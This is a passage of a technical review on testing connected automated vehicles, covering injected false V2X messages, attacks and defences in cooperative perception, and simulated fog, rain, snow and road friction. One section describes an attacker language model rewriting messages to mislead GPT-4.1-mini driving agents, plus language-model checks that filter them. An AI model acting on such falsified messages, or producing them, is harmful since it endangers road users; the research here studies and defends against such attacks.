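*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) adds 76 attack profiles, grouped into nine suites, to VaN3Twin, a platform that couples SUMO with ns-3. Its scenario has 1,870 vehicles and lasts an hour of simulated time. In the attack runs, 374 vehicles (20%) are attackers, another 150 react to V2X messages, and the rest follow SUMO's ordinary traffic rules.

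The receivers are rule-based. One application sets the speed according to the reported motion of the vehicle that seems to be ahead. Another brakes when it receives a report of emergency braking, and a third responds to predicted conflicts at intersections. If several applications request a speed at the same time, the emergency-brake application has priority, followed by the intersection application. SUMO then moves the vehicle at the chosen speed, and the vehicle's next status message reports its new motion.

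Gaber and colleagues ran the scenario once without attacks, once with each attack suite, and once with all suites combined. They linked a collision to the attack if at least one of the two vehicles was following a command based on a false message when they collided. They note that this link does not prove the false message caused the collision.

| Run | Attack profiles | Vehicles given commands based on false data | Collisions | Linked to the attack |
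|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Position | 5 | 11 | 74 | 1 |
| Speed | 7 | 46 | 105 | 17 |
| Acceleration | 6 | 52 | 62 | 3 |
| Heading and yaw rate | 19 | 34 | 75 | 0 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 18 | 49 | 66 | 0 |
| Replayed and stale data | 3 | 58 | 61 | 0 |
| Flooding and message rate | 3 | 69 | 65 | 0 |
| False identities and ghosts | 7 | 48 | 76 | 7 |
| Application-targeted | 8 | 20 | 60 | 1 |
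| All suites combined | 76 | 42 | 66 | 7 |

The speed suite had by far the largest effect, with 105 collisions compared with 66 in the run without attacks, an increase of 59%. Only 17 of the 105 were linked to a false message. The other 88 are still more than the total without attacks, so the attack either harmed vehicles indirectly or changed the traffic in a way that happened to cause more collisions.

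The other differences are hard to interpret. If collisions were independent chance events with an average of 66 per run, two runs would typically differ by 11 or 12. The changes outside the speed suite, which range from 6 fewer collisions to 10 more, are all smaller than that. The 60 collisions under application-targeted attacks are therefore not evidence that these attacks made traffic safer, and Gaber and colleagues warn against reading a lower total this way. The application-targeted suite includes false emergency-brake reports, but the controlled vehicles acted on such reports only five times in the whole run.

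Near misses can show effects that collision totals do not. The vehicle-dimensions run and the combined run each had 66 collisions, the same as without attacks, but encounters with a TTC below 1.5 s rose from 794 to 861 and 859 respectively, or by about 8%. By the same rough estimate, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 40, so the increases of 67 and 65 suggest an effect but are not conclusive.

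The detailed logs are stronger evidence than the totals because they show how a single false message leads to a crash. In one run, a stationary car reported a speed of 46.19 m/s, or 166 km/h. The car behind it was rolling at 0.57 m/s. At 402.21 s, the rear car's following application used the false speed to request 18 m/s, and the car accelerated. It hit the stationary car two seconds later, at 6.57 m/s. These speeds suggest it had travelled only about 7 m, so almost any forward-facing sensor would have detected the stationary car before the rear car accelerated.

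A second sequence, from the combined run, shows how an attack can spread. A stationary attacker falsely reported an acceleration of 1.9 m/s². Vehicle A received this message, requested a speed of 1.16 m/s and began to move, which it reported truthfully in its next status message. Vehicle B received that message about a second after the false report, requested 2.79 m/s and also began to move. During the interval that Gaber and colleagues plot, B's commands came only from A's truthful messages. No check on those messages could have protected B, because they were accurate. An open-loop test would also have missed this effect.

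Several features of the simulation limit how well the collision counts apply to a real driving agent. SUMO normally prevents a vehicle from going too fast to stop behind the one in front, but Gaber and colleagues switched this check off for controlled vehicles while application commands were active. The vehicles had no simulated cameras or LiDAR to check messages against. They normally sent only one status message a second, and a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m in that time. These choices may also explain some of the 66 collisions in the undisturbed run. Gaber and colleagues also disabled message security, which makes little difference for an insider who reports a false speed but removes any limit on false identities. All the runs used one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so the study cannot show how much the counts vary by chance.

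### Checking whether a status message is plausible

A plausibility check compares a message with the laws of motion, a road map or the sender's earlier messages. If a car reports 20 m/s and sends ten messages a second, its position should advance by about 2 m between messages. The stationary car that reported 46.19 m/s would fail this check at its second message, because its position should change by about 46 m each second. But each type of check misses some false messages.

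| False content | What can expose it | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| A stationary car reports a high speed | The reported position does not change | The receiver acts on the first message |
| A car adds 30 m to every position | The ego vehicle's sensors detect the car somewhere else | No sensor has a view of the car |
| An attacker invents a vehicle | The sensors show an empty road at that place | The ghost is behind a bend or a lorry |
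| An attacker sends old data again | The timestamp is out of date | The attacker signs the old data with a new timestamp |

The constant offset is the hardest of these to detect with checks that use only the messages. If a car adds 30 m to every position, the distance between successive positions stays correct and agrees with the reported speed. Signal strength can help, because if a car 30 m away reports a position 60 m away, its signal is 6 dB too strong for that distance. But this is less than twice the 3.7 dB of random variation in the radio model of Nagy and colleagues, so a single message is weak evidence. Averaging over many messages helps only if the variation changes from one message to the next.

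Comparing messages with data from the ego vehicle's own sensors works well when those sensors have a clear view, but V2X is most useful where they don't. For example, a bend hides a stationary car until the ego vehicle is 20 m away, and the car's messages place it 30 m further on than it really is. An agent that plans to brake gently, at 4 m/s², needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. It starts braking when the reported distance is 50 m, but the real distance is then 20 m and the car is just coming into view. Even if the agent brakes as hard as a dry road allows, it hits the car at 9.3 m/s. With correct messages, it would have stopped in time. False messages would not mislead an agent that rejected every message its sensors could not confirm, but that agent would also lose the warning when the messages were true.

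Researchers develop misbehaviour detectors mainly on simulated data. *VeReMi* (Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) introduced the first public, extensible dataset for this purpose. It contains labelled messages from honest and attacking vehicles, and the original version covers five ways of falsifying a position, according to Gaber and colleagues. *Simulation Framework for Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Networks* (Kamel, Ansari and colleagues, 2020) presents F2MD, which runs plausibility and consistency checks during the simulation, can pass messages to a machine-learning detector, and lets vehicles report suspicious senders. F2MD also generated an extended version of VeReMi, which covers 19 attacks according to *FAST-IDS* (2025), a paper that evaluates a detector on it. VeReMi is still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X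 Data* (2026) tests a learned detector on false positions, random speeds and delayed messages from the dataset.

A good result on such a dataset is open-loop. It shows how many false messages the detector finds, but not whether it finds them before the vehicle has to act, or how its false alarms affect the driving. Franceschini, Ghiro and Lo Cigno make a similar criticism of the literature, where most detectors work on stored simulation traces. They argue that a complete safety system also needs an emergency protocol that starts when a vehicle detects misbehaviour. In a platoon, discarding the leader's messages without such a protocol could be dangerous. Ansari and colleagues included the emergency-brake and intersection applications in VASP because VeReMi and F2MD give no direct way to assess how an attack affects such applications. Gaber and colleagues have not yet added misbehaviour detection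 to their closed-loop framework.

A controller can also try to correct false data instead of discarding it. In *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks*, Eslami and Yu (2026) give each vehicle in a platoon an observer for every communication link, a small model that estimates the false value an attacker has added so that the controller can compensate for it. They prove that the platoon's error eventually stays within a fixed bound, even if the false value grows without limit, as long as its rate of change is limited. A ghost that suddenly appears in front of a car does not meet this condition. The controller is rule-based, and they tested it only in numerical simulations.

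### False perception data

In cooperative perception, vehicles can share raw sensor data, feature maps or lists of detected objects. Lists are easy to falsify, because the attacker only has to send a bounding box in the wrong place. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes sharing raw data as impractical because it needs so much bandwidth. Most research therefore concerns feature maps. These are harder to falsify, because the receiver's neural network combines them with its own map and those of honest vehicles before detecting objects.

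In *CP-Guard*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that uses shared LiDAR features to draw an overhead map of the surroundings and label each part as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. Their attacker knows the whole model and computes a limited change to its own feature map that makes the victim's result as wrong as possible. The mean overlap with the correct map was 40.45% without an attack and 14.34% under the strongest of three attacks. The paper's lower bound, presumably the ego vehicle working alone, is 37.09%, so using the false data was much worse than having no partners.

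The defence splits the other vehicles into two groups and makes a map from each group's data combined with the ego vehicle's own. If a group's map agrees well enough with the map from the ego vehicle's data alone, the defence accepts the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group again, until it has isolated the attacker. With one attacker among 16 vehicles, this takes 8 comparisons instead of 16, but with four vehicles it doesn't reduce the number. When a single vehicle remains, the paper's pseudocode reverses the acceptance test described in the text.

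Under the strongest attack, the defended model reached 39.34% and kept about two thirds of the small benefit of cooperation. The test covered only perception, and no vehicle used the resulting maps to drive, so the fall to 14.34% can't be converted into a number of collisions.

Zhang and colleagues studied an attack that shifts the perceived position of a real vehicle by at most 0.5 m per frame, which is harder to notice than ruining the whole map. Older defences look for large disagreements. CAD, for example, raises an alarm when the shared result and a vehicle's own view conflict over about 2.7 m², but moving a 4 m long car sideways by 0.5 m creates a conflict of only about 2 m². Defences that compare entire feature maps do no better, because the attack changes about 50 of 140,000 map cells.

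Such a small error becomes dangerous in the software that runs after perception. A tracker joins the detections from successive frames into a path, and a predictor extends this path into the future. A car that seems to move 0.5 m sideways in 0.1 s seems to have a sideways speed of 5 m/s. Zhang and colleagues found that the shifts caused an error of about 1.4 m in the tracker, which typically grew to 3 to 5 m in the predictor. The victim vehicle then wrongly predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in, or fails to predict a real obstacle.

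Both cases were tested in closed loop in CARLA. The perception and prediction models were learned, but an engineered adaptive cruise control did the driving. The attacker was the only other vehicle that shared data with the victim.

- When the attack shifted a car from the next lane towards the victim's lane, the victim braked without reason on 9 of 12 roads. On average it lost 11.7 km/h, or 52% of its speed, within a second.
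- In the opposite case, the attack shifted a stopped vehicle out of the victim's lane. This delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases, with TTC falling from 2.6 s to below 1.5 s. In the worst case, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 s left.

These speeds are less than a third of the 20 m/s in the worked example, and both cases need another vehicle in a suitable position. Results on recorded data also varied by dataset. On the simulated dataset OPV2V, between 19% and 50% of attacks produced a predicted distance of less than 3 m between the two vehicles, which Zhang and colleagues treat as close enough to trigger emergency braking. On V2X-Real, which was recorded with real vehicles, only 7% to 11% of attacks did so.

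PoseGuard, the paper's own defence, first selects objects close enough to affect the driving. It then compares the shared detection of each object with the detection from the ego vehicle's own sensors. If they differ, it compares the vehicles' feature maps only in the small area around that object, where 50 altered cells are easy to notice. PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs. On recorded driving sequences, it detected 58% to 84% of attacks in the simulated data and about 50% in the real data, while the older defences detected at most about 13%.

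All 22 runs contained an attack, so they cannot show how often PoseGuard raises a false alarm. For the recorded data, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of undisturbed cases exceeded it. If the last step ran on every frame, at 20 frames a second, this threshold would produce an average of one false alarm a second for each object. The earlier steps should reduce this number, but a tester would have to measure by how much.

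PoseGuard also detects weaker attacks less well. It mainly detects the amplification that an attacker applies to its false features to outweigh the honest vehicles. Zhang and colleagues tried the attack without amplification on single frames. On the real data, 58% of these weaker attacks still moved the object approximately to the intended place, compared with 76% for the full attack. PoseGuard's detection rate, however, fell from 80.5% to 9%. They did not repeat the closed-loop runs with the weaker attack, so the perfect result in those runs applies only to an attacker who does not try to evade PoseGuard.

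### False messages in natural language

Some recent driving agents exchange written descriptions instead of numbers or feature maps. *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents in 32 closed-loop CARLA scenarios with four connected vehicles. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model that also processes images, drove each vehicle, so the driving policy itself was learned. Each message described the scene and nearby objects, and gave the sender's position, speed, heading, goal and intentions.

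Gao and colleagues used another language model as the attacker to rewrite messages. The attack could, for example, change fog to clear weather, invent or omit an object, or add noise to the numbers. They compared this with lost messages, late or repeated messages, and false content sent under several invented identities.

| Condition | Driving score | Driving score with defence | Route completed without defence |
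|---|---|---|---|
| Correct messages | 55.94 | – | 72.07% |
| No messages | 34.72 | – | 55.71% |
| Lost messages | 39.60 | – | 58.02% |
| Late or repeated messages | 42.30 | 46.26 | 58.08% |
| False content | 30.31 | 51.27 | 42.63% |
| False content and invented identities | 35.13 | 52.62 | 49.32% |

Vehicles that received false messages had a lower driving score than those that received none, mainly because they completed much less of their routes. The score alone does not show that they collided with other vehicles about half as often, at 0.55 collisions per kilometre compared with 1.04. The rate with correct messages was similar, at 0.51. Collisions with fixed objects rose from 0.15 per kilometre with correct messages to 0.41 with false ones.

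The defence uses three further language-model checks, run on the larger GPT-4.1. The first looks for harmful or malicious content in the message. The second compares the message's description with the ego vehicle's front-camera image, and the third compares it with other vehicles' messages and the sender's earlier reports. Each check gives a score from 1 to 5, and the defence discards the message if the average exceeds 2.5.

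This defence recovered 21 of the 26 points lost to false content, but only 4 of the 14 lost to late and repeated messages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attackers found with the share of accusations that were correct, was 62% for false content and 33% for late and repeated messages. An old message was true when the sender wrote it, so it may contain no false statement to find. A simple check of signed timestamps might work better here than a language model. Gao and colleagues' main results include no run with the defence on and no attack, so the harm from wrongly discarding honest messages is unknown.

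The undefended agent's score rose from 30.31 with no invented vehicles to 35.13 with three and 37.78 with ten, then fell to 35.51 with twenty. This is unexpected, because invented vehicles can seem to confirm one another's false messages, which should help an attacker. Gao and colleagues suspect that longer input gives the driving model more computation before it decides, even if the content is useless. To test this, they replaced the messages with meaningless dots, and the score rose from 34.72 without dots to 40.02 with the longest string. This supports their explanation, but they report the scores without error ranges, and differences of a few points over 32 scenarios could be due to chance. A tester who adds false messages to a language-model agent should therefore include a control run with meaningless text of the same length.

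The defence is also slow. With GPT-4.1 it took 0.98 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels almost 20 m. The fastest version, with GPT-4.1-mini, took 0.73 s, which still exceeds the limit of 20 to 500 ms that Gao and colleagues give for real-time use, and its F1 score was only 14%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as fast and had an F1 score of 75%. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may be faster or more accurate. The driving scores don't include the delay, because Gao and colleagues ran CARLA in synchronous mode. A tester who adds it must also decide whether the agent acts on the unchecked message in the meantime or drives without it.

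## Rain, snow and fog in camera and LiDAR data

Rain, snow and fog absorb and scatter the light that cameras and LiDAR depend on. A camera image loses contrast, and raindrops may cover part of it. A LiDAR misses distant objects and records points where there is only water or snow in the air. The same weather degrades the data that vehicles share with each other. The tests in this section change only the sensor data, and the next section covers grip on wet or icy roads.

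### Three ways to add weather

The easiest way to add bad weather to camera images is to let the simulator render it. The tester sets values for rain, fog and puddles, and every image then shows them from the camera's current position, even in a closed-loop test. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) used CARLA this way to test how well a perception network detects and locates a partly hidden stop sign, with precipitation at 0%, 33.33% and 66.67%. But rendered rain may not affect a detector as real rain does. In *Environment-aware Development of Robust Vision-based Cooperative Perception Systems*, Volk, von Bernuth and Bringmann objected that nobody had validated the weather in CARLA and similar simulators, and that the simulated rain left no drops on the windshield, though this criticism concerns older versions.

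A tester can also overlay weather on existing images, whether recorded or simulated. The crudest method puts the same pattern of streaks on every image. A better one uses a depth image, which gives the distance to the object in each pixel. For fog, the colour I of a pixel at distance d becomes

I′ = I · exp(−αd) + F · (1 − exp(−αd)),

where F is the colour of the fog and α is the attenuation coefficient, the rate at which fog removes light per metre. A distant car fades into grey while a near one stays clear.

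To simulate rain, Volk and colleagues use the depth image to place falling streaks between the camera and the background, then add drops to a virtual windshield and trace how light passes through them. In an earlier validation of the falling rain, simulated and real rain reduced the edges and corners detected by standard image-processing algorithms to a similar degree. This supports the rain model, but a neural network may respond to other features of the image.

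A neural network can also generate weather effects in images. In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) trained an image generator on clear and foggy photographs and also rewarded it for changing the angle that a learned steering model predicts. The angle changed by nearly 1 radian (almost 60°) on average. The generated fog was an adversarial perturbation and wasn't tied to a physical fog density, so the result can't show how far the model would steer wrongly in ordinary fog.

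The third method models how particles absorb and scatter light. The fog formula above is a simple version for cameras. LiDAR needs a fuller model because it sends out its own light and because weather can create false measurements as well as hide real objects.

### Fog in LiDAR data, step by step

A LiDAR emits a short pulse of light and calculates distance from the time the reflection takes to return. In clear air, the received power falls with the square of the distance R. In fog, a share exp(−αR) of the light reaches the object, and the same share of the reflection survives the way back. The received power is therefore

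P_fog = P_clear · exp(−2αR).

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, use this relation to convert a recording made in clear weather into a foggy one. Their program treats each point as follows:

1. It multiplies the point's recorded intensity by exp(−2αR).
2. It calculates how much light the droplets between the sensor and the object send back, in steps of 10 cm, and finds the strongest of these reflections.
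3. If the fog's reflection is stronger than the object's, it moves the point to the distance of the fog's reflection, in the same direction. It also multiplies this distance by a random factor between ½ and 2, because otherwise the false points would form a perfect circle around the sensor.
4. If the object's reflection is stronger, the point stays where it is, with its reduced intensity.

A real sensor also discards reflections too weak to distinguish from noise. The published program has no such cutoff, so a tester who wants weak points to disappear has to add one.

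In real fog, Hahner and colleagues observed many false points in directions with open space, but few where a hill or another solid object stood at moderate range. The comparison in steps 3 and 4 explains this pattern, since the object's reflection was stronger than the fog's. A test that scatters false points evenly around the vehicle misses the pattern, which matters because the agent would normally treat open space as drivable.

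Many tests need something simpler, and delete each point at random. A point at distance d survives with probability

p = exp(−αd).

For the stationary car 60 m ahead of the ego vehicle, p is exp(−0.6) = 0.55 if α is 0.01 per metre, and exp(−1.8) = 0.17 if α is 0.03. If the car returns 100 points in clear air, about 55 remain in the lighter fog and 17 in the denser one.

This formula counts the light's path in only one direction, although the pulse travels to the object and back. It also treats a share of light as a probability, but a strong reflection can lose half its power and still produce a point, while one already close to the sensor's limit disappears. The table compares the two models. Its last column gives the distance in fog at which the car's reflection is as weak as at 120 m in clear air, the assumed limit of detection.

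| Visibility | α per metre | Points left at 60 m, simple formula | Power left at 60 m, both ways | Greatest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.005 | 74% | 55% | 80 m |
| 300 m | 0.01 | 55% | 30% | 64 m |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 17% | 2.7% | 38 m |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 2.7% | 0.07% | 26 m |

At α = 0.01, the simple formula deletes 45 of the 100 points, although every reflection from the car is still strong enough to detect. At α = 0.03, it leaves 17 points, while a sensor with a fixed limit would detect nothing until the car was 38 m away. The error is more dangerous in the denser fog because the agent could pass a test in which a real LiDAR would have missed the car. A detector may recognize a car from 17 points, especially since random deletion leaves a different 17 in each scan.

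Real objects have bright and dark parts, so their points don't all vanish at one distance. Even so, the margin in the last row is small, because with 50 m visibility the LiDAR detects the car at about 26 m, and the ego vehicle needs 25.5 m to stop from 20 m/s on a dry road.

### What the fog model omits

The fog model of Hahner and colleagues is much more physical than random deletion, but it is still an approximation. They use only visibility to calculate the light that fog sends back. Visibility here is the distance at which 5% of the light remains, which is about 3/α. They also assume that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that all objects have the same reflectivity, and they ignore light that bounces between several droplets.

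Two fogs with the same visibility can contain droplets of different sizes and so send back different amounts of light. A modeller can use Mie theory to calculate how droplets of each size scatter light at the LiDAR's wavelength, then add up the results over all the sizes in a fog. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) compares this method with the visibility approximation. The Mie-based simulation put more fog points into the LiDAR data and reduced car detection accuracy by about 10% in strong advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over a colder surface. The visibility approximation overestimated detection in this dense fog, but the two methods gave comparable values in moderate fog.

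Raindrops and snowflakes are larger and further apart than fog droplets. A flake near the sensor can reflect a large part of one beam while the neighbouring beam passes freely. A single coefficient α averages over such events, so a snow model has to place individual flakes.

Hahner and colleagues trained five object detectors on clear recordings with simulated fog mixed in, then tested them on recordings made in real dense fog. For cars of moderate difficulty, average precision was 1.0 to 4.6 percentage points higher than after training on clear data alone. PV-RCNN, the best of the five without fog training, scored 77.05% on clear recordings and 46.00% in dense fog. Training with simulated fog raised its dense-fog score only to 47.38%. The simulation therefore has some value for training, but these results do not establish that a detector fails as often in simulated fog as in real fog, which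 a tester needs to know. Testing that would require recording the same scene with and without fog and comparing the real loss of precision with the simulated one.

### One weather state for all connected vehicles

A test of connected driving should fix one weather state for the scene and calculate its effect separately for each vehicle, because vehicles on the same stretch of road are in the same weather but have different views of it. In the framework of Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, the scenario file sets CARLA's weather, so all cameras share it. Volk and colleagues define each test by a traffic scenario, a weather condition and a list of vehicles with their cameras. They then add rain to each camera's image using that camera's depth image.

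Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a stationary car 60 m away in fog with α = 0.03, and a second connected car in the same fog is 15 m from the stationary car. The second car's LiDAR receives a reflection about 240 times stronger than the ego vehicle's does. The shorter distance strengthens it by a factor of 16, and the thinner layer of fog by a further factor of 15. The second car's LiDAR therefore detects the stationary car easily, while the ego vehicle's does not.

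Adding fog only to the ego vehicle's data gives its partners perfect sensors and exaggerates the benefit of V2X. Merging all the point clouds first and then attenuating every point by its distance from the ego vehicle underestimates the benefit, because it can treat a second car's measurement as if its light had travelled through 60 m of fog instead of 15 m. If the fog is patchy, all vehicles must use the same map of its density. The attenuation exponent then integrates the extinction coefficient α along each line of sight, so a vehicle outside the fog bank may detect objects that a vehicle inside it misses.

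Rain also weakens the radio signal, but only slightly. Volk and colleagues use a formula in which rain of 90 mm/h weakens a 5.9 GHz signal by about 0.5 dB per kilometre, compared with the 6 dB lost each time the distance doubles. A test in heavy rain can therefore leave the V2X link almost unchanged while the sensors lose most of their range.

### Whether shared data make up for lost range

In older work at the University of Tübingen, Volk and colleagues measured this for camera-based perception. Each vehicle in the simulation used Faster R-CNN, a neural network that finds objects in images. Some vehicles sent their positions and detections to the ego vehicle, which combined them with its own detections. The table gives the mean average precision without rain and in an extreme cloudburst of 90 mm/h.

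| Scenario | Other vehicles that share data | Ego alone, 0 mm/h | Ego alone, 90 mm/h | With shared data, 0 mm/h | With shared data, 90 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural road | 1 of 2 | 32.17% | 1.67% | 37.83% | 31.33% |
| Intersection | 40% of 15 | 15.86% | 8.64% | 32.98% | 22.59% |
| Highway | 40% of 20 | 10.63% | 0.00% | 28.27% | 23.75% |

On the rural road and the highway, sharing preserved most of the accuracy after the ego vehicle's own perception had almost or completely failed. Part of this benefit came from each sender reporting its own position, which rain on the cameras cannot affect. On the rural road, these reports alone gave the ego vehicle the position of one of the two other vehicles. Status messages could have provided the same information, so the table does not show how well a connected car can report a pedestrian or an unconnected vehicle in heavy rain.

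The test setup also affected the result in opposite directions. The network was trained on real road images from the KITTI dataset with no added rain, which probably made it worse in rain than a modern detector would be. But the system took each detected object's distance from the simulator's perfect depth image, which the rain did not disturb.

Sharing can also pass on bad data. *V2X-R* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a CARLA-based dataset of 37,727 frames with cameras, LiDAR and 4D radar, which measures an object's height and speed as well as its distance and direction. It adds simulated fog and snow to the LiDAR data. In its fog example, the combined point cloud reaches much further than the ego vehicle's own but also contains denser noise, because each vehicle contributes the false points around itself.

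They then tested whether radar can help remove this noise. Their denoising module works on the vehicles' combined LiDAR features. It first mixes in random noise with a known distribution, which is easier for a network to learn than the irregular noise from weather. It then removes the noise in three steps, guided by the radar features. The table gives results for AttFuse, a cooperative perception model. A detection counts as correct only if the volume shared by the detected and true boxes is at least 70% of their combined volume.

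| Input to AttFuse | Clear | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 76.09% | 61.52% | 45.54% |
| LiDAR and radar | 81.75% | 62.89% | 63.71% |
| LiDAR and radar, with denoising | 81.96% | 68.64% | 66.86% |

Even with shared data, the LiDAR version lost 15 points in fog (α = 0.06, or about 50 m visibility) and 31 in snow. The models had trained on clear and foggy frames but never on snow, so the loss in snow reflects both the flakes and the unfamiliar condition. Radar helped greatly in snow but hardly at all in fog until the denoising module was added.

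The weather simulation left the radar data unchanged. This favours any system that uses radar, because fog and snow weaken radar signals, though far less than they weaken light. Huang and colleagues also tested the denoising module on K-Radar, a set of real recordings from a single vehicle. It raised the average precision for cars in bad weather from 70.72% to 75.90%, so the module is useful outside the simulation too.

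Without the module, however, the same model scored higher on K-Radar in bad weather than in normal weather, where it reached 66.75%. The bad-weather scenes may have been easier, since the recordings come from different roads with different traffic. The weather itself is unlikely to have improved the model's detections.

Shared data can therefore replace much of the range lost to weather if a partner is close to the object, but the receiver must also handle the partner's false points. V2X-R does not show whether the added range outweighs the false points, because its weather results include no run in which the ego vehicle worked alone. Both studies tested perception models, and no driving agent acted on the detections.

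### Fog in a driving model that explains its decisions

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a learned driving policy with 10 billion parameters. It is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what it will do and why, and plans a path of 64 positions over the next 6.4 s. The study ran the model on 1,996 scenes from real recordings, first clean and then with each of eight perturbations applied to all cameras. The perturbations were two levels of fog, four levels of random noise, one darker version and one brighter version, but did not include rain or snow.

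For clean images, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths was 2.00 m. The study also counted how often the explanation changed by at least one word and how often the planned path deviated from the clean plan by more than 5 m, on its own measure of deviation.

| Perturbation | Average path error | Explanation changed | Deviation above 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest noise | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
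| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Brightness reduced to 40% | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Strongest noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Light fog changed the explanations about as often as the weakest noise, which had no significant effect on path error. Some of these changes may therefore reflect the model's sensitivity to any alteration of the image. Heavy fog had a clearer effect. In nearly 99% of the changed explanations, the action or the object mentioned was different, not just the wording. In one example under the strongest noise, the new explanation omitted the vehicle ahead and gave the action as continuing in the lane because nothing needed attention. The altered explanations did not indicate that the images were poor.

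Across all perturbations, the path deviation averaged 21.8 m when the explanation changed and 4.1 m when it did not. Priyadershi and Frtunikj define this deviation as the L2 norm of the difference between two whole paths, which is the square root of the sum of squared distances over all 64 positions. A deviation of 5 m is therefore a typical distance of only about 0.6 m per position, and 21.8 m is about 2.7 m. The path errors also fit this reading. The mean deviation over all the tests was 10 m, which is too large to be an average distance per position, because two plans that are each about 2 m from the recorded path on average can be at most about 4 m from each other on average. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe 5 m as enough to cross several lanes, which does not follow from their definition.

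They suggest using changes in the explanation as a warning signal. In heavy fog, this signal would have caught 60% of the deviations above 5 m and raised a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. But the method compares the explanation with the one for a clean image of the same scene, which a car in fog does not have. They propose comparing successive explanations instead, but have not tested this.

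The test was open-loop, with one altered input per scene. The recorded driver did not face the added fog, so sensible caution counts as an error. If the ego vehicle slowed from 20 m/s at a gentle 1 m/s², it would be an average of 7 m behind its constant-speed position over 6.4 s. Heavy fog raised the average error by only 0.09 m, which suggests that the model did not generally slow down. A closed-loop test could show whether the vehicle would then have hit something, but it would have to allow for computing time, as the model took 8 to 15 s per scene on the graphics card used.

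### Severity levels and real weather

*Lost in Fog* also shows how hard it is to translate a severity setting into weather. Priyadershi and Frtunikj set α to 0.3 for light fog and 0.7 for heavy fog, and equate these with visibilities of about 500 m and 100 m. If α were the attenuation coefficient per metre, as in the work of Hahner and colleagues, the visibilities would be 10 m and about 4 m. Visibilities of 500 m and 100 m would need coefficients of 0.006 and 0.03. A change of unit can't explain the difference, because the visibility falls by a factor of five while α rises by a factor of only 2.3. Their α may set how strongly the program whitens the image, but the paper doesn't define it clearly enough to tell. The results therefore apply to two strengths of an image effect and can't be taken as the model's performance at 100 m visibility.

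Image benchmarks typically number weather severity from 1 to 5, but these levels have no fixed physical meaning. Each level is a group of program settings, such as the opacity of a white layer or the number of streaks per image. The designers choose the settings to make the images progressively harder, so level 4 need not contain twice as much rain as level 2. Fog and snow at level 3 also need not be equally rare or dangerous. The same white layer can represent thin fog in front of a distant hill or dense fog in front of a nearby car, because contrast depends on both fog density and distance. CARLA's rain percentages do not correspond to fixed rates in millimetres per hour either.

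The tester can simulate the same fog in the camera and LiDAR models by choosing a visibility V and setting the extinction coefficient α = 3/V in both. If the simulator accepts only a fog percentage, the tester can place a black object at several known distances, measure its contrast against the fog in the image, and adjust the percentage until the contrast falls to about 5% at distance V.

Rain is harder to calibrate, because the rainfall rate alone does not determine the image. The rain model of Volk and colleagues accepts a rate in millimetres per hour, but it also has settings for the number and size of the drops on the windshield. In a real car, these depend on the wipers and the car's speed, and the length of the rain streaks depends on the camera's exposure time. At 20 m/s, a drop falling at 8 m/s moves 8 cm during a 10 ms exposure, while the car moves 20 cm. Two cameras in the same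 shower can therefore record very different images, so a test report should state the camera settings along with the rainfall rate.

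## Rain, snow and ice on the road surface

Rain, snow and ice shorten the range of cameras and LiDAR. They also reduce tyre grip, so the same brake command slows the car less. A test can change the grip without disturbing the sensors or the V2X link. In the model of the simulation loop, this change affects the transition, where the simulator turns the agent's command into motion.

### Friction and stopping distance

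On a level road the tyres together carry the car's weight mg, where m is its mass and g is 9.81 m/s². With a friction coefficient μ, the largest braking force they can pass to the road is μmg. To stop within a distance d, the car must lose its kinetic energy ½mv², so μmg · d = ½mv² and

d = v² / (2μg).

Mass cancels out of the formula, and doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. The formula assumes full braking from the first moment and leaves out reaction time.

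As a rough guide, engineers often assume a friction coefficient of 0.7 to 0.9 for dry asphalt, 0.4 to 0.7 for wet asphalt, 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow and about 0.1 for ice. The real value also depends on the tyre, temperature, speed and water depth. The table applies the formula to the ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary car 60 m ahead.

| μ | Example | Distance to stop from 20 m/s | Speed at the stationary car | Highest speed that allows a stop in 60 m |
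|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Dry asphalt | 25 m | Stops before it | 30.7 m/s |
| 0.5 | Wet asphalt | 41 m | Stops before it | 24.3 m/s |
| 0.3 | Packed snow | 68 m | 6.8 m/s | 18.8 m/s |
| 0.1 | Ice | 204 m | 16.8 m/s | 10.8 m/s |

On ice, the ego vehicle's stopping distance is longer than the 120 m LiDAR range assumed in the fog example. Even in clear air, it could not stop in time for an obstacle first detected at the limit of that range. It would have to drive more slowly or learn of the obstacle earlier, for example over V2X.

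### Weather that CARLA draws but does not simulate

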